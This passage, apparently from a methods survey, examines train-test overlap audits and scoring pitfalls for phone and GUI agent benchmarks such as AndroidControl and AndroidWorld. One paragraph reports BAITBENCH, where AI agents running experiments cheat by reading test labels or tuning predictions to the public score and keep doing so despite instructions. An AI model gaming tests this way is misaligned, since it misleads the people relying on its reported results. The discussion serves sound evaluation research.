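| Cosine of word counts | 0.82 | 0.88 |

No cut-off on these scores would flag the near-copy and pass the different task. Somebody has to read the pairs.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks. They selected the closest few pairs for each benchmark by several measures of shared wording, along with any exact matches, rather than setting a similarity cut-off. A language model then read both texts in full for 190 pairs, judging whether one reused the other, and found no reuse.

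Their definition of reuse includes tasks that rename the people or objects but keep the same distinctive structure and requirements. This could apply to Daniel's lunch, but a reviewer might decide that creating a calendar event is too ordinary to be distinctive. Much of what people do on phones is similarly ordinary. A strict reading would count any two AndroidWorld instances of one template as reuse, which goes further than the standard in most GUI papers.

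The 190 pairs were selected from roughly five million by measures that all depend on shared words, so a training task that restated a test item in different words might never have reached the reviewer. The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.006, which is only partly reassuring because the measure falls when the texts differ greatly in length. If a 1,000-word training task contained a 30-word test question in full, the similarity would be only 26/996, or 0.026, though the 13-word search would catch that copy.

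### What 0.7 and 0.9 mean

In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to audit a phone agent's training data. They turned every training goal and test instruction into a vector of 3,072 numbers and recorded how similar each training goal was to the closest instruction in a benchmark. The benchmarks were AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, which run in emulators, and MobileGym and the team's own MobileGym++ Bench, which use simulated apps.

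| Training goals | Benchmark | Mean similarity to closest test task | Highest | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,718 for SFT | AndroidWorld | 0.434 | 0.892 | 86 (1.1%) |
| 7,718 for SFT | MobileWorld | 0.391 | 0.851 | 30 (0.4%) |
| 3,916 for SFT | MobileGym | 0.458 | 0.826 | 18 (0.5%) |
| 3,916 for SFT | MobileGym++ Bench | 0.504 | 0.861 | 88 (2.2%) |
| 2,475 for RL | MobileGym++ Bench | 0.562 | 0.862 | 151 (6.1%) |

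No goal scores above 0.9, and none is an exact copy of a test instruction. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against near-copies like the calendar pair, whose word-count similarity of 0.82 also lies between the two cut-offs.

The percentages are shares of the training data, but the effect of overlap on a score depends on how many test tasks have a close match in training. The 151 RL goals above 0.7 could all resemble the same one of MobileGym++ Bench's 215 tasks, or they could each resemble a different one, which would cover 70% of the test. Counting the test tasks with at least one close training goal would show how many are affected. The RL stage also used only 512 tasks drawn at random from the pool, so probably only about 31 of the 151 were used.

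The table has no row comparing the RL goals with MobileGym, although RL helped more there than on any other benchmark. It raised the 27-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 48.4% to 51.2%. Yan and colleagues also ran MobileGym's 256 tasks every ten steps during RL as a validation set. If those scores influenced when they stopped training, they selected the model partly on its benchmark performance, and comparing goals would not reveal this.

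Auditors can choose a cut-off less arbitrarily by testing it on pairs whose relationship they know. With AndroidWorld, this is easy because an auditor could embed a few thousand pairs of instances from the same template and find the similarity score that most pairs exceed. If 95% scored above 0.8, a cut-off of 0.9 could miss many near-copies, while one of 0.7 would catch nearly all.

The auditor also needs pairs from unrelated templates, to see how often the cut-off raises a false alarm. Checking 7,718 goals against AndroidWorld's 116 tasks takes about 895,000 comparisons, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 90 pairs. That is close to the 86 goals in the table, so the auditor can't tell how many of those are real matches without reading them.

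Shortening the word window has a similar drawback. When Zou and colleagues searched for runs of eight words, numbers or mathematical symbols, they found 405 matching pairs, while the 13-word search had found none. They used the eight-item matches only to choose pairs for review, because such short runs may be common formulas. In phone tasks, phrases such as "open the settings app and turn on" would cause the same problem.

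### Screens that recur everywhere

Comparing instructions ignores the screenshots, which make up most of a GUI agent's input. Hashing the image file finds only exact copies, so auditors use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. One common version shrinks the screenshot to a grey thumbnail 9 pixels wide and 8 high. It then records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its right, which takes eight comparisons in each of the eight rows and gives a 64-bit hash.

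If the bits were independent coin flips, two screenshots would differ by 8 bits or fewer, the limit Wang and colleagues used, about three times in ten billion comparisons. Their search of AndroidControl made roughly 260 million comparisons, so chance can't explain why 35.0% of the test screenshots had a match. But the thumbnail is too coarse to separate copies from similar layouts. At that size, the alarm page with a 6:00 alarm looks almost the same as the page with a 7:00 alarm.

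Removing every test episode with a matching screen would be drastic. AndroidControl's test episodes average about 6.5 screenshots. If 35% of screenshots matched and the matches were spread independently, the share of episodes with at least one match would be

$$1 - 0.65^{6.5} \approx 0.94$$

The true share is probably lower because matches tend to cluster, but such a filter could still remove much of the test. Many of the removed episodes would match only because they pass through the home screen or a settings page, and most of the remaining episodes would involve unusual apps.

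Perceptual hashing also misses screens that look different but call for the same action. Dark mode puts light text on a dark background, which reverses many of the brightness comparisons and changes much of the hash. Another user's alarm page may have six alarms instead of one. In both cases, a user who wants to add an alarm taps the same button in the same corner.

A search for repeated decisions would have to combine several clues, such as whether a training step and a test step are in the same app, whether the user tapped an element with the same name, and whether the next part of the goal was similar. This search would match the two alarm pages despite their different colours, and it would ignore two episodes that open different apps from the same home screen. But it needs element names, which screenshot-only datasets may lack, and the auditor would still have to decide how similar two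 goals must be.

### Counting apps

Counting shared apps takes little work and catches overlap that the text and image searches miss. The auditor lists the apps in the training recordings and in the test, then checks which appear in both. The auditor has to match names with some care, because "Clock" can refer to different apps on different phones.

In *Learning with Challenges*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) count the apps shared by MobileGen's training and test data. MobileGen generates training episodes to suit an agent's current ability. They fine-tuned three models on 500 generated episodes each and tested them on AndroidControl-Curated, a corrected version of AndroidControl. They call this a rigorous test of out-of-distribution generalisation because only 20 of the test's apps had appeared in training.

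The number of apps doesn't show how much of the test they cover, so twenty apps may account for a large share of it, even though the original AndroidControl has 833. A single app can dominate a test, as Broccoli did in Gu and colleagues' unseen-app regime. The share of test episodes that use a training app would be more useful, and Wang and colleagues reported it when they compared AndroidControl with GUI-Odyssey.

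The count also covers only the 500 generated episodes. Earlier training of the base models, from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families, may have included many of the other apps. This is less of a problem for Kang and colleagues' comparison of data generators, which uses the same base models throughout, so earlier training can't by itself explain a difference in scores. On high-level instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 38.4% after training on MobileGen's episodes and 31.6% after training on the same number from GUI-ReWalk, another generator.

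*OpenMobile-2* shows that a text audit and an app count can give very different results. Only 1.1% of its SFT goals come within 0.7 of an AndroidWorld task, but Yan and colleagues built their data from emulator apps that include Broccoli, Tasks, OsmAnd, Clock and Audio Recorder, the five AndroidWorld apps that Gu and colleagues held out.

In another experiment, the team trained agents on 2,000 emulator recordings and varied only the number of apps those recordings covered. With 15 apps, the agent completed 73.7% of AndroidWorld tasks in those apps and 60.7% in apps absent from training. With 53 apps, including the same 15, the figures were 71.4% and 67.5%. The gap shrank from 13.0 points to 3.9, so harder tasks in the unfamiliar apps probably explain no more than about four of the original 13 points. Comparing instructions would not reveal the advantage of having trained on an app, because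 an agent can learn an app's menus from goals that don't resemble any test task.

### Searching a finished model

When the training data are secret, as they are for UI-TARS and the Qwen base models, the model itself is the only thing to search. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. The auditor gives the model a test screen and its instruction and measures how improbable the model finds the recorded response *y*, averaged over its *K* tokens:

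$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}, \text{screen}, \text{instruction})$$

Training on an item lowers this loss, but so does ordinary competence, because any good agent assigns a high probability to tapping the plus button. The auditor therefore needs comparison items that are equally hard and that the model can't have seen, such as new episodes recorded under the same conditions.

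AndroidControl offers a partial substitute for new episodes, because Li and colleagues drew its in-domain test set at random from the same distribution as its training set. If a model has a clearly lower loss on the training set, it probably trained on that set but not on the test set. If the two losses are equal, the model may have trained on both or neither, and the auditor still needs new episodes to tell which.

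Arbitrary details can be better evidence of recall than the choice of button. In the alarm example, the button is 120 pixels wide and the annotator tapped at (510, 2090), down and to the left of its centre. A competent model would tap somewhere on the button, but repeatedly reproducing annotators' off-centre taps to the pixel would point to recall. Wu and colleagues used the same idea in *Reasoning or Memorization?* when they had Qwen complete the wording of MATH-500 problems. This kind of test needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models whose probabilities aren't available.

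A negative result is harder to interpret. If developers replaced each tap with the centre of the button before training, a model could memorise every test step without ever reproducing an annotator's off-centre tap. RL can also leave fewer traces than SFT, because a reward for hitting the button doesn't teach the annotator's exact coordinates.

The difference in loss may also be too small to measure. If the loss varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, then with 3,897 in-domain test steps and 74,722 training steps, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.016. An auditor could reliably detect only a gap of 0.03 or more. Steps from the same episode tend to resemble one another, which raises that limit. If a model saw the test episodes only once among millions of other steps, the gap might well be below the limit.

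## Why step accuracy can mislead without any overlap

A model's step accuracy might be a poor guide to how well it uses a phone, even if an audit could prove that no test material had reached the model. The recorded action may be one of several that would work, or it may be wrong, and two teams may score the same action differently. These problems can change a score as much as overlap can, so a surprising score isn't evidence of overlap until someone has ruled out these other causes.

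### One recorded action, several right ones

In the alarm task, an agent might set the hour on a clock dial or switch to the keyboard and type 6. The annotator did one of these, and an offline test marks the other wrong. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability: a match shows that the action was right, but a mismatch doesn't show that it was wrong. They give an example with a single decision and two imaginary agents:

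| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the recorded action | 20% | 40% |
| Chooses another action that works | 70% | 10% |
| Chooses an action that fails | 10% | 50% |
| Offline score | 20% | 40% |
| Real success | 90% | 50% |

Agent 2 scores twice as high offline and fails five times as often.

For tasks with several steps, Yang and colleagues prove a lower limit on live success:

$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

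- *J* is the probability that the agent completes a task on a live device.
- *H* is the largest number of steps a task may take.
- *M* is the offline score, the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action on a stored screen.
- *η* (eta) is the average probability that it chooses a different action that would also work. This leaves 1 − *M* − *η* as the probability of a truly wrong action.
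- *C* measures how far live use departs from the recordings. For each screen and each step number, divide the probability that the agent is on that screen at that step by the screen's share of all recorded steps. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

The proof assumes that a task can fail only if the agent takes at least one wrong action. At any live step, the probability of a wrong action is at most *C* times the probability on stored screens. Over *H* steps, the probability of at least one wrong action is at most *H* times that bound.

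Suppose a task takes five steps. On stored screens, an agent chooses the recorded action 80% of the time, a different action that also works 15% of the time, and a wrong action 5% of the time.

| Value of *C* | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 5 × 1 × 0.05 = 75% |
| 2 | 1 − 5 × 2 × 0.05 = 50% |
| 4 | 1 − 5 × 4 × 0.05 = 0% |
| 5 | Below zero, so no guarantee |

The top row is less reassuring than it looks beside the 77% (0.95⁵) that independent errors would give. Even for an agent that follows the annotator perfectly, *C* is 5 if each step has its own screen. The opening screen then makes up a fifth of the recording, but the agent is certain to be on it at step 1, and 1 divided by 1/5 is 5. With *C* at 5, the agent must act correctly on 98% of stored screens for the theorem to guarantee even 50% success.

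An ordinary offline test doesn't measure *η* either. If an evaluator knows only that *M* is 80% and cautiously sets *η* to zero, the guarantee is already 0% at *C* = 1. The theorem also requires the recordings to include every screen the agent can reach, but a single wrong tap may open a screen that was never recorded. The formula is therefore more useful for listing what can go wrong than for predicting success.

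*C* matters in practice because stored screens come from people who were mostly doing the task correctly. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope with screens that a mistake has produced. They replayed other agents' attempts at AndroidWorld tasks up to just before or just after the first mistake, then let a new agent continue. Across 312 cases, GUI-Owl-32B's success rate fell from 41.4% when it took over before the mistake to 28.2% when it took over after, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 62.2% to 58.3%. The two agents had done about equally well on the same tasks from a clean start (60.6% and 61.5%), and a test on an annotator's screens would not reveal that GUI-Owl-32B's success rate drops more after a mistake.

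Benchmark designers can reduce the number of valid actions that go uncredited by recording every action that works. *SecAgent* did this for CMGUI-Bench, a test of 2,574 steps from 390 episodes in Chinese apps. For instance, annotators accepted either tapping the search button or choosing a suggested query. GUI-R1-7B, an agent trained with RL, got 70.5% of these steps right but only 7.9% of whole tasks, while OS-Atlas-7B got 69.6% of steps and 10.0% of tasks.

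Some gap between the two measures is inevitable, because an agent with an independent 70.5% chance of getting each step right would complete about 10% of tasks of this length. But GUI-R1-7B is also particularly weak at declaring tasks finished, getting only 8.7% of those steps right, compared with 84.2% of clicks. If every episode ends with such a step, the agent can't get more than about 8.7% of tasks entirely right, even if it makes no other mistakes.

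### Do offline and live scores rise together?

Yang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score directly. They saved checkpoints of agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters during RL and tested each one on AndroidControl's high-level instructions and on AndroidWorld. Some runs used KL regularisation, which penalises drifting from a reference model, and others didn't. The agents had trained partly on AndroidControl, so the offline test was in-domain.

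| Checkpoints | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely scores on the two tests follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the tests agree on the order of the checkpoints. Across all checkpoints, the Pearson correlation was 0.76. The scores are clearly related, though pooling two model sizes may account for some of the correlation if the larger model does better on both tests.

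The evidence that the penalty makes offline scores more predictive is weaker than the table suggests. The published significance levels imply about 14 checkpoints in each group. With so few, a standard test of the difference between 0.89 and 0.63 gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, even if we treat successive checkpoints of the same run as independent.

Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument is that the penalty limits both *C* and *η*. The limit on *C* is very loose, however. If *ε* is the largest permitted KL divergence from the reference model on any screen, and *ρ* is the share of the rarest recorded screen, the penalty allows *C* to grow by

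$$\frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

For five steps, *ε* = 0.01, and 8,444 equally common screens, that is about 6,000. The argument gives a reason to expect a benefit but no useful estimate of its size.

The penalty seems to have produced better agents. Training rewards rose almost identically with and without it, but without it, scores on both tests later fell. Results for several versions of the 3-billion-parameter agent show that scores on the two tests are only loosely related. The offline column uses AndroidControl-v2, a cleaned sample of the benchmark.

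| Training | AndroidControl-v2, high-level | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 45.7 | 5.2 |
| Modified SFT | 44.5 | 13.0 |
| Modified SFT, then RL without the penalty | 49.8 | 21.7 |
| Modified SFT, then RL with a small penalty | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| Modified SFT, then RL with a large penalty | 49.8 | 20.0 |

Modified SFT adds examples without written reasoning and gives more weight to the words and coordinates of the action. It lowered offline step accuracy by 1.2 points but raised live successes from 6 to 15 of the 115 tasks. Choosing between the two versions by step accuracy would therefore have meant picking the one that completed fewer tasks.

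Yang and colleagues found much closer agreement when they trained models only to locate elements, a task with one target and one step per question. Across checkpoints, scores on two benchmarks for this task had a correlation of about 0.98 without any penalty. This fits their explanation that long tasks and uncredited actions weaken the correlation. However, both benchmarks are offline, so one would expect them to agree more closely than an offline benchmark and a live one.

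### Correcting the labels

Some recorded actions don't work at all. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) revised a subset of AndroidControl's high-level test. They first changed the click rule to accept any point inside the target element, instead of judging clicks by their distance from the recorded point, and then corrected tasks that looked faulty.

| Agent | Original | With the new click rule | With corrected tasks too |
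|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 75.3 |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5 | 49.4 | 54.4 |

Every agent gained more from the looser click rule than from the corrected tasks. Li and colleagues' own test already accepts a click anywhere inside the element, so most of the improvement comes from dropping a stricter rule that later evaluators adopted, not from correcting AndroidControl's tasks.

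Qwen3-VL-235B's gain in the middle column must also have another cause. Its accuracy in choosing the type of action rose from 67.3% to 82.9%, although a new click rule shouldn't affect whether the agent clicks or scrolls. For the other four agents, this accuracy changed by about two points or less. Qwen's accuracy in locating elements rose by only 1.6 points, so most of its 10.5-point gain probably reflects a change in the prompt or in how the software parsed its answers.

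To find faulty tasks, Leung and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1 and flagged every task that all three failed. A language model then examined each flagged task and the agents' failed attempts, and proposed a new instruction or answer. People checked a large random sample of these proposals.

The paper gives three kinds of fault and an example of each:

| Fault | Share | Example | Correction |
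|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 37.63% | Swipe left in an art app that already shows the search results | Click a relevant result |
| Unclear task | 24.13% | Get inspiration from a named artist's work | Tell the agent which section of the app to explore |
| Several valid actions | 8.12% | Type a recipe into a search bar | Also accept a click on the bar |

Leung and colleagues describe these as shares of AndroidControl's samples, but Qwen alone passed 61.2% of the original test, so the three agents can't all have failed 70% of it. The figures are more likely shares of the flagged tasks. They estimate that about 30% of the benchmark has problems, and 70% of that is about 21% of the benchmark.

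Some of the corrections do not fix errors. The new instruction for the artist task tells the agent where to look, but the high-level test partly measured whether the agent could work that out itself. The original search-bar label may only reflect Li and colleagues' decision to merge a click on a text field with the typing that follows. Accepting the click is fairer to agents that work in smaller steps, but the original label followed a consistent rule.

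### Do the correcting models gain an advantage?

This procedure could favour the three agents whose failures determined which tasks were reviewed. All three had failed every flagged task, so a correction could only raise their scores or leave them unchanged. Another agent might have matched the old answer and then lost credit under the new one. The procedure also misses any wrong label that one of the three happened to match, so that agent keeps the undeserved point.

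The corrections did not obviously favour the models that helped select the tasks. They added 4.8 points for Qwen, 3.1 for InfiGUI-R1, 4.3 for GUI-R1-7B, 5.0 for GUI-R1-3B and 6.2 for Magma-R1. The paper doesn't specify which size of GUI-R1 helped select the tasks. If about 20% of all tasks were corrected, Qwen passed only about a quarter of the corrected tasks afterwards, so the reviewer did not simply adopt Qwen's answers as the new labels.

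Magma-R1's gain warrants more caution because Leung and colleagues trained that agent themselves. They say they selected its 2,400 training samples from AndroidControl-Curated, but their written algorithm draws the samples from the original dataset. If the samples came from the corrected test, Magma-R1's score would also have an overlap problem.

Yang and colleagues made AndroidControl-v2 by removing steps instead of rewriting them. They took 500 steps that an earlier project had sampled and used Qwen3-VL-32B to check whether each recorded action fitted the annotator's description of that step. This left 398 steps. The paper puts AndroidControl's error rate at about 20%. The filter removed almost exactly that share, so the estimate may depend on Qwen's judgement.

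Filtering can also favour a model family. If Qwen3-VL-32B misjudged an unusual but correct action, the filter removed a step that would probably also be hard for other Qwen models. The two strongest GUI-Libra agents are built on Qwen3-VL, so they could benefit. Scoring them on all 500 steps, or on steps filtered by an unrelated model, would show how much.

A fairer audit would have people check a random sample of all steps, including those that every model passed, so that labels aren't chosen for checking because they already look suspect. Even then, removing steps whose recorded action doesn't match the description wouldn't solve the problem of several right actions, because a recorded tap can fit its description when another tap would have worked just as well.

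### One agent, several AndroidControl scores

GUI-R1-7B appears under four sets of conditions in these two papers. "Location" is accuracy in finding the right place to tap.

| Test | Action type | Location | Complete step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, original | 62.5 | 65.1 | 46.3 |
| Leung and colleagues, new click rule | 63.3 | 76.9 | 53.2 |
| Leung and colleagues, corrected tasks | 66.5 | 82.6 | 57.5 |
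| Yang and colleagues, AndroidControl-v2 | 61.8 | 58.3 | 39.7 |

The lowest score comes from a test with cleaned labels, so label errors can't explain it. Action-type accuracy on that test is almost the same as on Leung and colleagues' original version, and the scores differ mainly in location. The two teams used different steps and different click rules. With only 398 steps, sampling error alone could also shift the complete-step score by several points.

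The rule for scoring clicks has a large effect on step accuracy. Suppose a screen is 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high, and the annotator tapped the alarm button at (510, 2090). The button spans 480 to 600 across and 2,000 to 2,120 down. A tap at (650, 2060) misses the button but still passes a rule that allows an error of 14% of the screen. It may also pass Yang and colleagues' rule, which assigns a tap to the nearest element in the accessibility tree. A tap at (590, 2010) hits the button but fails a rule that requires the exact recorded point.

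Leung and colleagues write that the older rule often allows no error. They can't have used a zero-error version for their original scores, because no agent would reproduce the annotator's exact pixel 65.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues write that GUI-R1's own tests used a distance threshold, and they object that a fixed threshold treats small and large buttons inconsistently.

The prompt can also affect step accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested all agents under one protocol as far as they could, which removes one source of unfairness but may give some agents an unfamiliar format. If an evaluator deletes "open app" from the list of permitted actions, Yang and colleagues' agent usually scrolls to find the app, which is marked wrong when the recorded step is "open app".

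*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) avoids this problem by leaving "open" actions out of its AndroidControl comparison. It lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 62.9% on high-level instructions, against 46.5% on AndroidControl-v2. The AgentCPM-GUI team published the same 62.9% figure, so it may come from their test.

"Open app" actions made up 7.7% of the steps used to test UI-R1. Assuming the same share here, restoring them would lower the 62.9% score to 58.1% if the model failed them all, or raise it to 65.8% if it passed them all. The omission could therefore explain at most 4.8 points of the 16.4-point gap. On action type alone, the model scores 75.1% in one test and 62.8% in the other, and failing every "open app" step would lower the first score only to 69.3%. The click rule doesn't affect action type, so the remaining difference must come from the prompt, the action list or the choice of steps.

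### Repeating the AndroidWorld tests

Live testing does not depend on one recorded answer, but it introduces other sources of variation. Before studying recovery from mistakes, Lim and colleagues re-ran many agents on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks from a clean start. They used Docker, which packages software in isolated containers, and also tested some agents in a separate emulator set-up.

| Agent | Published score | Emulator | Docker |
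|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | not run | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 54.3 | 48.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4 | 75.9 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9 | 66.4 | 67.2 |

Differences between set-ups can evidently produce large gaps in either direction, so Qwen3.8-27B's 27.6-point drop does not necessarily mean that its developers trained on the test. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B lost 25 points on the same benchmark between Lim and colleagues' two set-ups, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher in Docker than its developers had reported.

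Ordinary variation between runs doesn't look large enough to explain a gap of 27.6 points. Lim and colleagues tested six agents four times each in Docker with identical settings. No agent's scores varied by more than 5.2 points, and three agents' scores hardly varied at all. Some variation remained despite fixed seeds because a screenshot can capture an animation halfway through, recently used apps can change places in a list, and some checks depend on the time.

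Turning written reasoning on or off can matter more. Qwen3.8-27B completed 62 tasks with its reasoning mode on and 46 with it off, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found that adding software to summarise progress after each step also helped, raising Qwen3-VL-4B from 27.0% to 36.5% on AndroidWorld and Qwen3-VL-8B from 30.4% to 39.1%. A published score may therefore depend on a prompt and helper software that a re-run doesn't reproduce.

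Overlap doesn't clearly predict a lower score in a re-run. An agent that had trained on AndroidWorld's templates would have that advantage in both tests, so both scores would be too high. Overlap could still contribute to a drop if the agent had memorised a route that depends on details of one set-up, such as the order of recent apps. But the same change could also cause an agent that had never trained on the benchmark to fail. To separate these explanations, an evaluator has to keep the prompt, software and settings fixed and change the tasks or the apps, as *Same Tasks, Different Apps* did.

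## Choosing splits, checkpoints and wording for an honest report

Developers have to make most of the decisions behind an honest score before training starts, because they can't take a test episode back out of a trained model. Suppose a team is planning an invented agent, Heron-8B. The developers will fine-tune a general vision-language model on AndroidControl and then apply RL to stored steps from AMEX. They want to know how well the agent copes with unfamiliar apps. They could work in this order:

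1. Write down the claim, including how the test will differ from the training data.
2. Reserve test data at the level the claim needs: whole apps for a claim about new apps, a whole benchmark family for a claim about a new benchmark.
3. List the reserved episodes by identifier and freeze the list before SFT.
4. Remove everything on the list from the data for every stage, including the data for reward models and for choosing between versions.
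5. Score the finished agent once.

*Succeed or Learn Slowly* is a good example of the first step. It describes AndroidWorld as out-of-distribution relative to AndroidControl, but adds that their task domains overlap and that "almost all" of the apps are new.

Copying AndroidControl's official split is not enough to reserve apps, because its 64 unseen apps are unseen only relative to its own training portion. AMEX covers 192 apps, and if any of the 64 are among them, Heron will train on those apps during RL on AMEX. Heron's developers therefore have to drop the AMEX episodes that use any of the 64.

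Heron's developers also need validation data that resembles the test. Li and colleagues provide 137 validation episodes with 690 steps, but by their counts every app in AndroidControl is either in the training portion or among the 64 unseen apps, so the validation episodes can't include an app that is absent from both. To choose the checkpoint that does best on new apps, the developers have to take more apps out of training, say 40 apps with 604 episodes.

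Each entry in the frozen list needs the dataset, its version and the episode number. Every sample made from an episode should keep all three so that the developers can still filter it. For emulator tasks, the list should give the template and the values that fill its blanks, not just the seed.

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, which reserves GUI-Odyssey for its out-of-distribution test, is a useful example. It states that no GUI-Odyssey episode was used for training, validation or choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), whereas many papers mention only training. The statement covers only the team's own fine-tuning. Their model is built on Qwen3-VL-8B and ranks actions that other agents propose, and any of these models may have been trained on GUI-Odyssey earlier.

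The researchers also tested on only 160 GUI-Odyssey episodes of 4 to 12 steps, although the dataset averages about 15 steps and the paper describes this as a test on longer tasks. The result supports a claim about tasks of moderate length that cross several apps.

### How choosing by test score leaks information

Suppose Heron's developers save ten checkpoints during RL, run them all on the test and release the best one. They have used the test's answers to choose the weights, even though no test item entered training. If two checkpoints differ mainly on steps where several actions would work, choosing the one that happens to agree with the annotators more often brings the annotators' preferences into the agent.

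The size of this effect depends on how noisy the test is. If *K* checkpoints are equally good, the best of their scores will exceed their true accuracy by about

$$c_K \times SE \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

where *SE* is the standard error of one score, *r* is the correlation between the checkpoints' scores, and *c*<sub>K</sub> is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal values, about 1.54 for ten. With *r* at 0.5, the excess is about 0.7 points on AndroidControl's full test, where the standard error is about 0.7 points. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, the excess is about 5.

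Choosing among prompts and reward settings has the same effect. If the developers also try five prompts and four reward weights with every checkpoint, they have 200 versions to choose from, and the expected excess on AndroidWorld approaches 9 points. A line such as "begin by opening the app" may stay in the prompt only because it raised the AndroidControl score, and the agent then follows one of the benchmark's conventions.

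*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that run machine-learning experiments. In one of its tasks, every label is a random coin flip, so a model's expected accuracy without cheating is 50%. An agent can still raise its score on the public test by reading the labels or by adjusting its predictions until the score improves. In runs that AI judges classed as cheating on this task, the median accuracy gap between the public test and a hidden one was 25 points. Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts reduced the cheating rate across all three tasks only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Developers who let AI agents tune a GUI agent should therefore store the test answers where those agents can't read them.

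Gu and colleagues avoided one form of this leak by scoring their saved checkpoints only after training ended, so the test results could not influence the run. That protection works only if the developers also decide beforehand which checkpoint to report, because picking the one with the best test score would again let the test results influence the outcome.

Wang and colleagues are unusually clear about how they made their design choices. They used the validation split to choose the variant, weight and confidence threshold of the component that re-ranks clicks, and the in-domain test for everything else. Their in-domain score is therefore partly a development score, and the score on the other 827 test episodes is better evidence. The two scores differ by 13.4 points on high-level instructions. This gap may slightly overstate the effect of unfamiliar apps and tasks, although selection on a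 test of this size would usually add only a point or so.

Test information can also enter an agent through its code. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) improved a phone agent over 27 rounds without changing its underlying models. They developed it on twelve AndroidWorld seeds, froze the code and then tested it on three seeds they had declared in advance. It completed 98.0% of tasks on average.

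The team had developed the agent on the same 116 templates, so the new seeds don't test it on new ones. Only 92 of the tasks had fresh instances. Some of the new rules are also triggered by particular wording, such as a request for a route through named places. Favreau and colleagues disclose these rules and acknowledge that the changes may still favour the benchmark. They also tested the agent on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short tasks with simple web controls. They had never used this set in development, and the agent beat the earlier version on it by 7.1 points.

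### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to consult a holdout set, meaning data kept out of training for checking results, many times without overfitting to it. The developer never sees the holdout scores directly. An algorithm called Thresholdout answers each query as follows:

1. It compares the version's average score on the training data with its score on the holdout.
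2. If the difference is below a threshold, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold also varies randomly. Ignoring the noise, suppose the threshold is 2 points. A version that scores 72% in training and 71% on the holdout gets the answer 72%. A version that scores 76% in training and 71% on the holdout gets the answer 71% and uses up one unit of the budget.

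GUI agents often score much higher on their SFT data than on new episodes, so they would exhaust the budget quickly. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate can replace the training score, so Heron's developers could use a validation score. But the official validation split has a margin of error of about 4.6 points at 70% accuracy, so its score would often differ from the holdout score by more than 2 points by chance alone.

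The theoretical guarantee also requires an enormous holdout. Let *m* be the number of versions, *B* the budget, *τ* the largest acceptable error and *β* the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For the values used here, the theorem's condition reduces to

$$n \geq \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

independent holdout examples. For 100 versions, an error of at most 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and the smallest possible budget of 1, that is about 5.5 million. AndroidControl's test has 1,543 episodes. The method may work with fewer examples than the theorem demands, but on a benchmark of this size it comes with no useful guarantee.

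The paper also gives a bound that is easier to apply. If everything the developers have learned from the holdout fits into *k* bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2<sup>k</sup>. Choosing one of eight checkpoints reveals three bits, so a misleading result that would occur once in 1,000 tests of a fixed checkpoint can occur at most eight times in 1,000. Seeing all eight exact scores can reveal much more. For most GUI projects, the simplest policy is to make every choice on validation data and use the test set only at the end. The developers may still run the finished agent on it several times, provided they fix the number of runs beforehand and report every run.

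### Error margins for steps that belong together

A test score varies with the choice of test items, even when no test items have leaked into the training data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a sample from a larger population of possible questions and recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For independent right-or-wrong items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

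Steps in an episode are not independent. An agent that misunderstands a goal may get several steps of the episode wrong. If episodes average *m* steps and two steps from the same episode have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

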